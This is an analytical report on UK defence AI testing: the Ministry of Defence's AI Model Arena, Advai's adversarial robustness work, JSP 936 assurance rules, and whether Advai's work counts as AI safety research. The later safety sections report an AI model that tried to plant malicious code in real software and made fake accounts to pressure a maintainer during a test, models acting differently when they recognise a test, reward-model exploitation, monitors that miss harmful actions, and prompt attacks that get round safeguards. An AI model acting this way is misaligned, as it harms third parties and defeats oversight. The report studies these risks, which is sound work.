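Comparing models quickly doesn't guarantee that the ministry will buy them quickly. *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?* (Coulter, 2026) reports that founders and investors in defence companies were still worried about prolonged procurement when the government announced the taskforce. According to CSIS, the ministry used to take an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million. In April 2026 the ministry introduced a three-month route for software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment. The Arena's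 speed would matter a great deal if that route works as planned, because eight weeks of testing would be a large part of the total, but it would make little difference if awards still take years.

### Realism and tuning to the test

Fawcett says the Arena is not a benchmark because it tests models in scenarios with changing conditions, incomplete data and attempts at deception, whereas a traditional benchmark scores them on a narrow, fixed dataset. He concedes that developers can train a model to do well on a known test without making it reliable in the field, but argues that scenarios avoid this problem.

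Scenarios can be more relevant than a general collection of photographs. Finding partly hidden vehicles at several heights and in poor light, for example, is closer to a drone detector's real job. But if every model is tested on the same scenarios, a supplier who knows them can prepare for them, as with any other benchmark. DAIC describes the Arena as a way to automate evaluation against "Defence benchmarks", and the first stage of the swarm competition had its own dataset.

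The Arena's feedback makes it easier for suppliers to tune their models to the test. A supplier that learns its model misses vehicles in snow may collect more snowy pictures, which is what the ministry wants, or adjust the model to the test's snow effect. Either would move the model up the leaderboard, so the Arena has the same problem as Advai's retests with artificial fog.

Live leaderboards also reward repeated attempts. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions of a detector, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and keeps the best result on 1,000 images. If the versions' errors are independent, the best score will be about 91.8%. Versions of one model usually share many errors, so the gain would normally be smaller, but it would still be due to chance.

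The usual protection is to score the final models on held-out images and to limit the number of attempts. Neither DAIC nor Advai has stated whether the Arena does this. Any public test images would be a further problem, because some models might already have trained on them. DSEI Gateway's *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025) reports that the models would use either open-source training data or data from the ministry.

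The staged competition is a better answer than the word "scenario" to the concern that suppliers could tune their models to the test. In Stage 2, suppliers were to work on increasingly representative data, and the ministry also planned to use feedback from live exercises. A detector tuned to the Stage 1 dataset would have no particular advantage in an exercise with new terrain, weather and vehicles. Even an exercise leaves some problems untested. Hogan Lovells warns that evaluation before deployment cannot settle the questions that arise once several users depend on a tool and it moves closer to operational decisions.

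### Neutrality

DAIC and Advai both call the Arena "vendor-neutral". A ministry spokesperson told DSEI Gateway that every supplier would have the same problem and opportunity, and that the platform would assess them automatically against the same criteria. This should help small firms, which may have good models but little experience of writing military bids. It also makes it harder for an official to favour a familiar contractor.

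Firms still don't start from the same position. A long-standing military supplier may own thousands of military images, while a newcomer has to rely on public data and whatever the ministry provides. Entrants to the swarm competition also had to register on a second system, a list of approved suppliers for innovation and scaling work. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Commercial X Dynamic Market* (2025) presents that list as a remedy for the "valley of death", the gap between a promising prototype and a large order. A firm that first heard of the competition when the notice appeared had only 12 days until the closing date, though the ministry did offer an open information session and a recording on request.

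Identical tests may also be unfair for a technical reason. If Advai made attacked images using YOLOv3 as its surrogate model and gave them to every entrant, detectors similar to YOLOv3 would probably do badly, while others might do well because the attack transfers poorly to them. The ranking would then partly measure how much each model resembles the surrogate.

Tailoring the attack to each model would give a better estimate of how the model performs against a determined enemy, especially if the supplier has added a defence. But the models would then face different images, and one might score better because the testers were less successful in designing its attack. Advai could reduce this problem by applying the same rules to every model. For example, it could allow the same size of change, the same access and the same number of steps, then keep the most damaging attack on each image. Fawcett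 says that every model in the Arena faces identical tests, which could mean either the same images or the same rules.

It is also unclear whether suppliers must upload the whole model or can keep it on their own server, with the platform sending images through the API and collecting the answers. The second arrangement would protect the supplier's intellectual property but limit the security test to black-box attacks.

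### The independence of the tester

Advai helps to design the tests, supplies the platform and evaluates the models. It does not appear to sell detectors of its own, so it has no obvious entry to favour in the swarm competition. That makes it more independent than a large contractor that both builds and tests AI. Automatic scoring also makes it hard for Advai to favour anyone once the tests have begun.

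Advai's other business could still create conflicts of interest. If the Arena draws on the same library of tests as Versus, the toolkit that Advai sells to developers, a supplier with a Versus licence could practise on tests similar to the Arena's. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the ministry could guard against it by requiring Advai to declare which entrants are its customers.

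Advai's retraining system, which DASA mentions, could create another conflict of interest, because a company that can sell fixes for faults has some interest in finding them. This is less serious in a competition, because all the entrants face the same tests and finding faults in every model would not change the ranking. It would matter more if the ministry relied on Advai to decide whether the winning model was good enough to use.

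Mistakes are a more likely problem than favouritism. If Advai chose a weak attack or an unrepresentative set of images, the error would affect every score on the leaderboard, and comparing the models would not reveal it. The customer helps design the tests, which offers some protection if its staff know enough to challenge Advai. CSIS doubts that procurement staff generally do, citing the parliamentary Defence Committee's finding that AI expertise had limited influence on decisions about what to buy.

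CSIS would keep DAIC in charge of the Arena and have Dstl provide secure facilities and help design tests and adversarial conditions. Dstl is well qualified for this because it paid for Advai's research on attacks and has its own scientists. CSIS also wants the ministry to buy assurance directly from accredited outside firms that are independent of the system they assess. Advai could meet that condition for most suppliers' models, but not for the Arena itself.

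The UK Ministry of Defence may already be looking for an alternative to the Arena. In an open letter to defence staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), its leaders promised to work with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, to explore ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". The letter doesn't mention the Arena, so the new capability could add to it, check it or eventually replace it.

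Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology will use its own exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. The British ministry could combine this approach with Advai's platform. Dstl, which collects images in trials such as the one in the Solent, could keep back a set that neither Advai nor the suppliers see before the final round. If one model's score then fell much further than its rivals', the likely reason would be that its supplier had tuned it to the earlier tests.

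## Assurance: what test results can justify

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. A detector can score well on images its supplier has never seen and still be unsuitable for a mission, so before the armed forces rely on it, somebody has to explain why the score is a good guide to how it will behave in service.

### Testing, certification and compliance

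Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introductory guide, separates assurance from the work that supports it. A test checks a single function against a pass mark, while an evaluation combines many tests and some experimental use into an overall judgement. Verification checks whether the developers met the specification, and validation checks whether the result meets the user's need. Assurance draws on all of these and on evidence of how the developers worked, such as whether they checked the labels on their training images, but it doesn't guarantee that the system is safe.

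Compliance means following rules, and certification is a formal statement from a recognised body that a product meets a standard. If a rule requires a robustness test but sets no minimum score, a supplier with a fragile detector can still comply.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, treat the decision to field a system as a further step that weighs the test evidence against operational need, cost and schedule. An army under attack might reasonably field a detector despite thin test evidence because the alternative is worse, but the urgency would not make the evidence any stronger.

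### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out the reasoning in full. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes it as a hierarchy of claims, in which the lower claims rest on concrete evidence and together justify the top claim.

For example, the top claim might be that a detector is acceptable for helping a drone crew find vehicles over open farmland in daylight. It could rest on two further claims, that the detector finds at least 85% of vehicles in those conditions and that the crew can tell when conditions have changed. A score of 91% on 2,000 photographs is evidence for the first of these, but it only measures performance on those photographs. Applying it to the farmland requires an argument that the photographs are representative, which means knowing what camera took them, in which seasons, and who labelled them.

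Richard and colleagues worry most about cases where the claims and evidence look sound but nobody has examined the link between them. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that AI agents (systems that pursue goals over many steps) tend to undermine. Their study excludes conventional machine learning, so its detailed findings don't apply to an ordinary image detector. An unexamined link between claims and evidence would still weaken any assurance case.

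A good assurance case also includes evidence of the system's failures. Dstl tells developers to try to make the system misbehave, and warns that if they find no failures, they probably haven't looked hard enough. Advai's attacks are most useful for this part of the case.

Dstl also paid for *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), which contains 135 pages of model arguments for systems that include machine learning. A template can stop an author from forgetting a step, but someone still has to judge the finished case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how hard it is to find objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same verdict. It also notes that safety can conflict with intellectual property, because a supplier may want to hide the inner part of its case.

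### What JSP 936 requires

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is its main policy on the subject. It covers everything from personnel software to object detectors in surveillance systems. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice.

| Subject | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Set targets for the operating context and demonstrate them with a confidence that fits the risk | Show that the design isn't tuned too closely to the training and test data |
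| Test data | Keep separate training, test and verification data | Collect verification data separately, including cases on and beyond the operating limits |
| Unusual inputs | Test boundary conditions and realistic edge cases; demonstrate safe behaviour outside the limits | Give measures of how much of the operating range the tests covered |
| Attack | Analyse threats, including misleading inputs and poisoned data; report known weaknesses to the risk owner | Reduce the openings for attack as far as is practicable |
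| In service | Monitor performance and conditions; test old and new behaviour after each update | Write long-term support into contracts, with access to data and algorithms |

JSP 936 adds a third meaning of "robust" to the two that Advai uses. It defines robustness as responding appropriately to inputs outside the intended design. A detector that recognised that the fog was too thick and handed the task back to a person could be robust in this sense, even if it found no vehicles.

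The policy sets no pass marks and doesn't prescribe which attacks a test must include. It lets the risk owner, the person accountable for accepting the risk, decide whether the evidence is adequate, on the grounds that AI is too varied for detailed instructions. This is sensible for a document that covers both chatbots and weapons, but two teams could follow it and still run tests of very different difficulty. A team that cannot meet a requirement may also depart from it after assessing and managing the extra risk. If the doubts about assurance are too great, the ministry must not adopt the AI.

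Testing matters more under JSP 936 than it might for ordinary software. The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain how a model reached an individual decision, and relies on tests to establish the overall level of risk.

### Sign-off and suppliers

Each of the ministry's large budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its AI projects have proper assurance. Each organisation's board must also send a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials. Karner and colleagues report that the ministry has appointed these officers to help its budget holders develop their own approaches to assurance.

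Who approves a project depends on its risk rating, which combines likelihood and impact. An organisation can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the Investment Approvals Committee, and severe and critical ones go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating describes the risk that remains when the safeguards work as intended. If a team overestimates how well its detector resists attack, it may rate the risk too low and seek approval at too junior a level.

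The ministry must have the same confidence in AI from a supplier as in AI it builds itself. Ministry teams must make suppliers demonstrate their competence, justify any third-party software, and document where their training and test data came from. For a civilian robot or vehicle, they must also identify the "military delta", the difference between its original conditions and military ones, and test for loss of performance.

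JSP 936 instructs the ministry's own staff, so its effect on a supplier depends largely on the contract. CSIS reports that the duty to monitor performance is not yet a concrete contract term. AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, part of a project with Dstl, lists the second part of JSP 936, an ethical risk toolkit, as unavailable to the public. The law firm Burges Salmon recommends DAIC's AI Practitioner's Handbook to suppliers as an indication of the evidence the ministry expects.

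A firm like Advai can supply part of that evidence. It cannot accept the risk on the ministry's behalf.

### Three hundred trials without a failure

Even a perfect test result supports only a limited claim. If a detector fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A detector that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9%, of passing 300 trials in a row, and one that fails more often has a smaller chance. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

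Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends partly on what Dstl calls exposure, meaning how many systems are in use and for how long. If 500 drones each make 20 searches a day, the failure-free test result is compatible with almost 100 failures a day.

The calculation also assumes independent trials. Consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, so 300 frames from ten flights may contain little more information than ten trials. If all the frames in a flight succeeded or failed together, the limit would be about 26%. Even with 300 independent trials, if only six were in snow, the limit for snow would be about 39%.

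The largest gap is that an opponent can choose the conditions. Suppose the detector always fails under one combination of camouflage and camera angle, and never otherwise, and that this combination makes up 0.5% of the conditions from which testers draw at random. The detector would have a 22% chance of completing all 300 trials without a failure. The testers' 1% limit on the failure rate would be correct for random conditions, but an enemy who discovered the combination could use it on every vehicle and make the detector fail every time. More random trials would make the testers more likely to find the weakness first, but would not put a limit on the failure rate against such an enemy.

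### How closely the tests resemble the operation

An assurance case needs four more premises to conclude from a good test result that a model is fit for use. The tests must resemble the operation, the attacks must have been strong enough, the model must behave the same way inside the whole system with its operators, and neither the model nor the threats can have changed since the test. If the ministry were 90% sure of each premise and the doubts were unrelated, it would be only about 66% sure of all four. If any premise were false, the ministry would lose its reason for trusting the score, though the detector could still be fit for use.

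Tests cannot exactly resemble combat, because the enemy helps to decide where and when the fighting happens. Simulated images add further doubt because, as JSP 936 warns, a model may respond to different features from those that people notice. A simulated forest can look convincing to an official and still lack the features the detector uses.

Testing the detector across the right range of conditions is enough, however, only if the ministry then keeps it within that range. JSP 936 allows limits on where, when or for what function a system is used, so a detector tested only in summer could be approved for use only in summer. Dstl adds that the coverage has to be meaningful, which may require similar numbers of images from each type of environment.

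The most convincing support would come from a field trial with the real camera over the intended terrain and a comparison of real and simulated scores for the same scenes. The ministry has an Experimentation and Trials Unit for realistic tests. But Karner and colleagues found that some defence and security organisations lack the facilities to test AI continuously in representative conditions.

### The strength of the attacks

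*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) concludes that a certification argument based only on best-case conditions will fail once an adversary is present. Adding attacks to the test helps only if the attacks are good, and many published defences failed when researchers adapted their attacks to those defences.

No test can include every attack, and a tester who always assumes that the enemy has the model's weights and unlimited time may reject detectors that would have served well. The assurance case can instead rest on a narrower threat model, such as an enemy who has printed textures but no copy of the detector. The ministry would then need evidence from intelligence and security staff that the enemy has no copy, and a plan for when the enemy captures a drone carrying one.

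The best evidence from the test itself would come from a team independent of the supplier. This team would know about any defences, try to defeat them, test its most promising patterns outdoors and report what worked. Dstl wants this kind of red-teaming to be an integral part of testing. It also recommends looking for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker can plant by changing a small amount of training data.

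### The detector inside the whole system

Testers may run a detector on a powerful computer with clean image files. On a drone, the detector may run on smaller hardware that stores numbers less precisely, and it may receive video from a vibrating camera. Dstl warns that such hardware can change a model's answers, and that a correct answer is useless if it comes too late. JSP 936 requires teams to analyse and mitigate the differences between the test environment and the final system.

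The operators can make an even larger difference. In a hypothetical mission, a detector draws 100 false boxes. An operator with time to look rejects 95 of them, so five errors get through. The same operator, tired and watching four screens, rejects only 60, so 40 get through, eight times as many, although the detector's test score is the same. Richard and colleagues argue that the presence of an operator does not prove human oversight, because people may not understand what the system is doing or have time to intervene. They are writing about AI agents, but a person who checks a detector's output in a hurry has a similar problem.

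Integration can also make a system safer than the model inside it. A second sensor might pick up a lorry that the camera missed, and Dstl suggests that a simple monitor built from conventional software can reduce the confidence needed in the AI itself. To show that integration has made a system safer, testers would need the complete system, real crews, a realistic workload and some detections they know to be wrong. JSP 936 requires users to be involved in testing. The Model Arena can supply little of this evidence because, as Karner and colleagues note, such competitions are poorly suited to AI built into platforms.

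### Changes after the test

CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use as conditions change and adversaries adapt. An update that lets a model recognise a new vehicle can make it worse at recognising an old one.

The ministry's answer is to retest after updates and monitor the system in service, and JSP 936 requires both. Retesting is fairly straightforward if the testers have kept the old images. Monitoring is harder in war, because a crew can see the false boxes but usually not the vehicles the detector missed. If the detector's recall fell from 92% to 60%, the screen would just show fewer boxes, and the crew might think there were fewer vehicles. To measure the misses, people would have to label a sample of the recorded video or compare the detections with another source.

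Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions under which the evidence expires and making somebody responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The evidence for a drone's detector might expire when the model is updated, a drone is lost to the enemy, or unfamiliar camouflage is first seen.

### Law, targets and human judgement

Even if all four premises were true, the result would justify only a claim about finding vehicles. A detector can label a lorry correctly without determining whether it carries ammunition or medicine, or who is standing beside it, and a more robust detector would also be better at finding civilian lorries. International humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

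JSP 936 deals with these matters through other checks. Projects must take legal advice from the start, and uses of AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, receive special attention. Teams must also analyse how tasks are divided between people and the AI, so that humans stay accountable for the effects. The ministry's general principle is "meaningful human control", exercised through human involvement that suits the context.

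Robustness tests can help people exercise that control. An operator who knows the detector does badly in low sun has a reason to doubt it at dusk. That knowledge is of little use to a commander with ten seconds to decide, and a robustness test doesn't measure what people do in that time.

The ministry also allows the argument that the AI carries no more risk than the person or system it replaces. This is reasonable if the testers measure both under the same conditions. A detector that misses 8% of vehicles finds more of them than a tired analyst who misses 20%, but the analyst may also have been judging whether each vehicle was a legitimate target, and somebody would still have to do that.

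### The ministry's ability to test AI

In December 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to "proceed with caution" on military AI, Computer Weekly reports. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* followed in February 2024, and JSP 936 was published that November.

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) described a gap between the ministry's rhetoric and reality, and complained that the ministry too often treated AI as a novelty. The committee, which listed Advai among the sector's small firms, wanted the ministry to become more comfortable with taking risks and developing systems quickly. It deliberately left questions of safety and reliability to the Lords, so its report is evidence of slow adoption rather than of poor testing. The committee published the government's reply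 in April 2025 as *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025).

That October, Luke Pollard, a defence minister, answered a parliamentary question about the merits of placing testing requirements on private AI contracts. He pointed to the rule in JSP 936 that bought AI must meet the same standards as the Ministry of Defence's own, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). His answer does not establish whether the ministry has the staff and equipment to enforce this rule. The ministry had already cautioned in its cover note to JSP 936 that the policy was in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

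The officials and suppliers whom Karner and colleagues interviewed in 2025 gave a similar account. They saw "pockets of excellence" in the ministry's assessment of technology generally, but described its AI assurance as "nascent" and "not mature". Defence also had limited secure computing, and one interviewee said colleagues saw assurance as standing still while others ran towards delivery. There is no certification scheme for assurance firms, so it is hard for a buyer to tell whether a company like Advai is good at its job. The research centre CETaS (2024) had warned that AI from industry could bring opaque supply chains and too little security testing into national security work.

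In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas in which JSP 936 was still difficult to apply, including the adequacy of evidence and the interaction between people and AI. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an AI-written summary of their paper, they concluded that the policy is a foundation but needs better methods, guidance and skills.

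One government interviewee told Karner and colleagues of an ambition for officials to set the criteria and thresholds, outside firms to test against them, and the government to check the results. This would supply the pass marks that JSP 936 lacks, provided the ministry had enough expertise to choose them well.

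## Whether the work contributes to AI safety research

Advai says it works in AI safety, and DASA calls it a leader in the field. Researchers use the term for two kinds of work, and Advai's work fits one much better than the other.

The first kind tries to make AI systems dependable despite errors and attacks. A detector that misses a lorry in fog or under a printed texture is unsafe in this sense. The second kind, which researchers call alignment, tries to prevent capable systems from pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI, defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given".

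In July 2026, for example, AISI discovered that Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had tried to get malicious code into real software during one of AISI's tests of hacking ability. The model had also created fake accounts to press the software's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI investigated the incident partly as a failure of alignment.

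Advai can contribute to either kind of research only if its methods bear on the problem and its results can reach other researchers. A private test may make one customer's detector safer, but other researchers learn nothing from it.

### Robustness on the research agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists robustness as one of four safety problems, alongside monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers wider risks such as cyberattacks. The paper defines robustness as resilience to adversaries, unusual situations and rare extreme events. Advai tests for most of this, so its subject counts as safety research in the first sense.

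Much of the field was studying tiny changes to images, and they also urged researchers to look more at visible attacks, attacks the defender has not seen before, and attackers with limited access to the model. Advai's printed patches and black-box textures fit this advice well. Its NCSC experiment, which changed each pixel by 1%, is closer to the kind of study they thought the field relied on too heavily. Advai has described that experiment in some detail but published almost nothing about the patches.

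Hendrycks and colleagues favour problems that are likely to get harder, or that greater capability makes worse. The evidence suggests that stronger models don't become robust without special effort. If they did, robustness would be a poor choice. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied programs that play the board game Go better than any human but lose to odd strategies that a human amateur could beat. They tried three defences, including adversarial training, and newly trained attackers defeated all three.

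Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in AI agents. Nearly all agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 attempts by an attacker, and larger or more capable models were not much more resistant.

Direct work on safeguards has made more difference. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. The testers still found some way round every system's protections.

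### From pixels to words

Attacks on language models have the same mathematical form as attacks on images. The attacker again keeps the model fixed and searches for the input that best serves his goal, but he can look for text to add to a request:

find the added text *a* that maximises the probability of the unwanted answer, given the request and *a*

The search is harder with text. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly lighter and follow the gradient from there, but words are discrete, so he can't adjust "lorry" in the same way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible additions of 20 fragments, far too many to try one by one. But the attacker is often the user, so he doesn't have to hide the added text.

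Some researchers work on both problems. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), covers attacks on image models and on language models. One of his examiners, J. Zico Kolter, also co-authored Zou and colleagues' study of agents.

An attack on agents that read a computer screen could combine the two kinds. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems* describes a project, due to run until June 2027, on whether ordinary-looking pictures on websites could carry hidden instructions for such agents. Alasdair Paren, one of the researchers, says these attacks transfer too poorly between models to be practical against most closed frontier systems for now. The team wants to find out whether better methods could overcome this or the obstacle is more fundamental.

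Advai has worked on the same question for years, because it also arises when attacking an enemy's detector. A record of which image attacks transferred, which failed and under what conditions would be useful to the Oxford team, even if all the examples involved vehicles. This is probably where Advai's defence work comes closest to current research on frontier models.

### Advai's work on language models

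*Securing the Future of LLMs* (Carruthers, 2023) describes Advai's move from vision to language models. Its defence customers had mostly wanted work on vision, and research on attacking language models was immature. Advai planned to attack language models, find the causes of failure that several models share, and then work out why the attacks succeed so that developers can prevent them.

Carruthers says that Advai could already carry out such attacks, but he names no models and gives no success rates. He also says that research groups around the world were producing new attacks every week. Repeating their attacks shows competence, but Advai would contribute to research if it explained why the same attack works on different models. The article contains no such explanation.

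DASA claims that insights from Advai's early work "transferred directly" to the security of language models. That is plausible for the general approach of treating an attack as a search, but less so for the specific attacks, because a printed camouflage pattern has no obvious equivalent in text and Carruthers himself describes vision models as easier to attack.

### Reward models and monitors

Advai's methods connect most directly to alignment through the reward model, which scores a language model's answers by how well they match human preferences. Training then adjusts the language model to give more high-scoring answers. Carruthers describes the reward model as the most likely source of alignment problems and argues that developers should test it as rigorously as any other model.

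Hendrycks and colleagues had similarly argued two years earlier that a system that learns to maximise a score has an incentive to exploit its errors, much as an attacker exploits errors in a detector. In their example, an AI agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.

This can happen without an attacker. Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are random with a typical size of one point. The highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average, for the same reason that luck inflates the top score on a 100-model leaderboard. Training that repeatedly favours the highest-scoring answers therefore tends to favour those the reward model overrates.

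Monitors have a similar weakness. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use one language model to review another's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, to block harmful actions. If a monitor misses 5% of harmful actions at random, an agent with 20 different ways of doing the same harm has about a 64% chance of having at least one that the monitor would miss. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that oversight is also getting harder, because AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

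A company that specialises in finding inputs that classifiers get wrong could reasonably test reward models and monitors. That would be useful to researchers working on safety in the second sense. Carruthers explains why reward models need such tests but doesn't report any test results.

### Robust but misaligned

Robustness researchers generally assume that a system has the right task and that bad conditions or an outsider might prevent it from doing that task. Alignment research concerns the possibility that the system is pursuing the wrong goal. A model could resist every attack on its inputs and still pursue such a goal, and its robustness would then make it more reliable at causing harm.

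Carruthers treats "alignment" as another name for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. AISI uses the word for an outcome that training may fail to produce. The difference affects what a test can show. If a chatbot refuses every forbidden request that Advai's testers try, its fine-tuning has held up well against users. The test would not show how the same model behaves as an unsupervised agent on a long task, the situation that concerns AISI.

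Testers also cannot learn from an object detector how a more capable system would behave when a rule conflicts with its goal, because a detector doesn't make plans or decide which of its instructions to follow.

### Models that recognise a test

An object detector processes a test picture exactly as it would the same picture from a live camera, but a language model may recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

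This awareness matters most if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes how Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Mythos 5.2, a later version of Mythos 5. Anthropic found internal evidence linking awareness of a test to something the model chose to do in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

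If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will understate the danger. Suppose a model breaks its limits in 4% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see it fail in 0.2% of trials, and they would have about a 55% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials. More trials would not help, because the measured rate would settle at 0.2%, a twentieth of the true rate.

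Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

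Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that advanced models might learn to behave differently under observation. They cited simple digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" when monitored, and cars that Volkswagen designed to get past emissions tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

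Advai's approach might still help with part of this problem. A tester could give a model the same task many times, change only the clues that suggest a test, and measure whether its behaviour changes. This would treat those clues as one more condition to vary, like fog. But the tester would have to know which clues the model uses, and every version of the task might look like a test to a very capable model. Advai has not described any work on this.

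### Papers, tools and data

Two searches of arXiv, where most machine-learning researchers post their work, found no papers by Advai's staff. One was for authors who gave Advai as their affiliation, and the other was for Damian Ruck, the Advai researcher with the clearest link to a public safety project. Papers may still exist, because the searches would miss any that appeared only in a journal or were written by other employees who gave a university as their affiliation.

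The public project was an AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared tests. A benchmark suits Advai's expertise, and other researchers can use it. Advai's *Company News* lists Ruck's contribution in April 2024 but doesn't describe it, and a benchmark of this kind can have dozens of contributors.

Advai reserves its library for clients, whereas Zou and colleagues released their benchmark and evaluation framework so that others could test agents in the same way.

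The experiment with the NCSC falls between these two approaches. Carruthers described the results in a blog post that doesn't link to a paper, code or data. Another laboratory could run a similar experiment but could not check Advai's numbers.

### York and the Alan Turing Institute

In November 2023, Advai announced a Knowledge Transfer Partnership with the University of York. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, runs this scheme to help businesses use academic expertise. A graduate usually works at the company on a joint project, supervised by university staff. Knowledge flows mainly from the university to the company, so the partnership is better evidence that Advai was learning from researchers than that it was contributing to their work.

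Such a partnership can still lead to papers. The academics would probably be among the authors, but if they gave only York as their affiliation, the searches for Advai and Ruck would have missed those papers. The announcement in Advai's news list doesn't give the project's subject or any results.

Advai also lists itself as an "expert contributor" to a report on generative AI in national security from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. DASA credits the company with contributing to the institute's framework for AI security, which may be the same document. Advai files its entry under "Interviews" as well as "Partnerships", so its contribution may have been an interview, which would be much less than joint research.

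### The Frontier AI Taskforce

Advai's most direct link to research on advanced AI came in October 2023, when it won a contract with the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. The government had launched the Taskforce that year with an initial £100 million and later turned it into what is now AISI.

*Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), an announcement republished by North East Technology Park, covers new contracts with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty AI. They were to study how AI could improve human capabilities in specialised fields, and the risks around current safeguards. Advai's share was probably the safeguards. The company's press release, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Mason-Rutherford, 2023), describes the work as exploring the limitations and vulnerabilities of large language models and their implications for security.

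The Taskforce had 11 partners by the end of that month. Hogarth (2023), its chair, said their expertise covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour. OpenMined, another partner, published a list of the partners that includes Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which both study whether AI systems might deceive or work against their developers. Advai's place on this list shows that officials building a safety research team considered its skills relevant, but not that it worked on deception, because the Taskforce chose partners for different kinds of expertise.

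The announcements don't name a report, dataset or tool that Advai was supposed to deliver. Government Transformation's *Frontier AI Taskforce creates safety research team* reports that the findings would inform roundtable discussions with groups including civil society organisations. Hogarth also planned to present the Taskforce's research on the first day of the government's AI summit that November. Advai's results may therefore have reached influential people within weeks, even if other researchers could not read them.

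Sully hoped the contract would lead to an "enduring relationship". Advai's list of partnerships, which runs to November 2025, has no later entry for the Taskforce or AISI. Confidential work might not appear there, so the list is only weak evidence that the relationship ended.

Methods can also spread when staff change jobs. One known example is Bergna, the former Advai researcher who worked on camouflage. His confidentiality agreements may limit what he can pass on, although he can presumably use his general skills elsewhere.

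### A university contract from the same month

Dstl's explainability contract with City, University of London began on 1 September 2022, four days before Advai's one-shot contract, and was worth about half as much. According to Dstl, the City project was part of the research behind the Defence AI Centre, and one of the aims of that research was to develop good practice in managing AI's vulnerabilities.

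The university had a duty to publish its research. The published contracts with Advai show no similar duty, though the redactions could hide one.

It is harder to tell whether the university's results reached other researchers. The project was due to end in August 2023, but one search of arXiv and one of the wider web found no paper that names the contract. The university's repository contains a doctoral thesis on a similar subject, *Explainable AI for object detection from autonomous vehicles* (Hogan, 2025), but there is no established link between it and the project. Academics sometimes publish years after a project ends or leave out the contract's name, so the university may well have met its obligation. So far, the comparison shows no clear difference in what outsiders can find, although the rules clearly differ.

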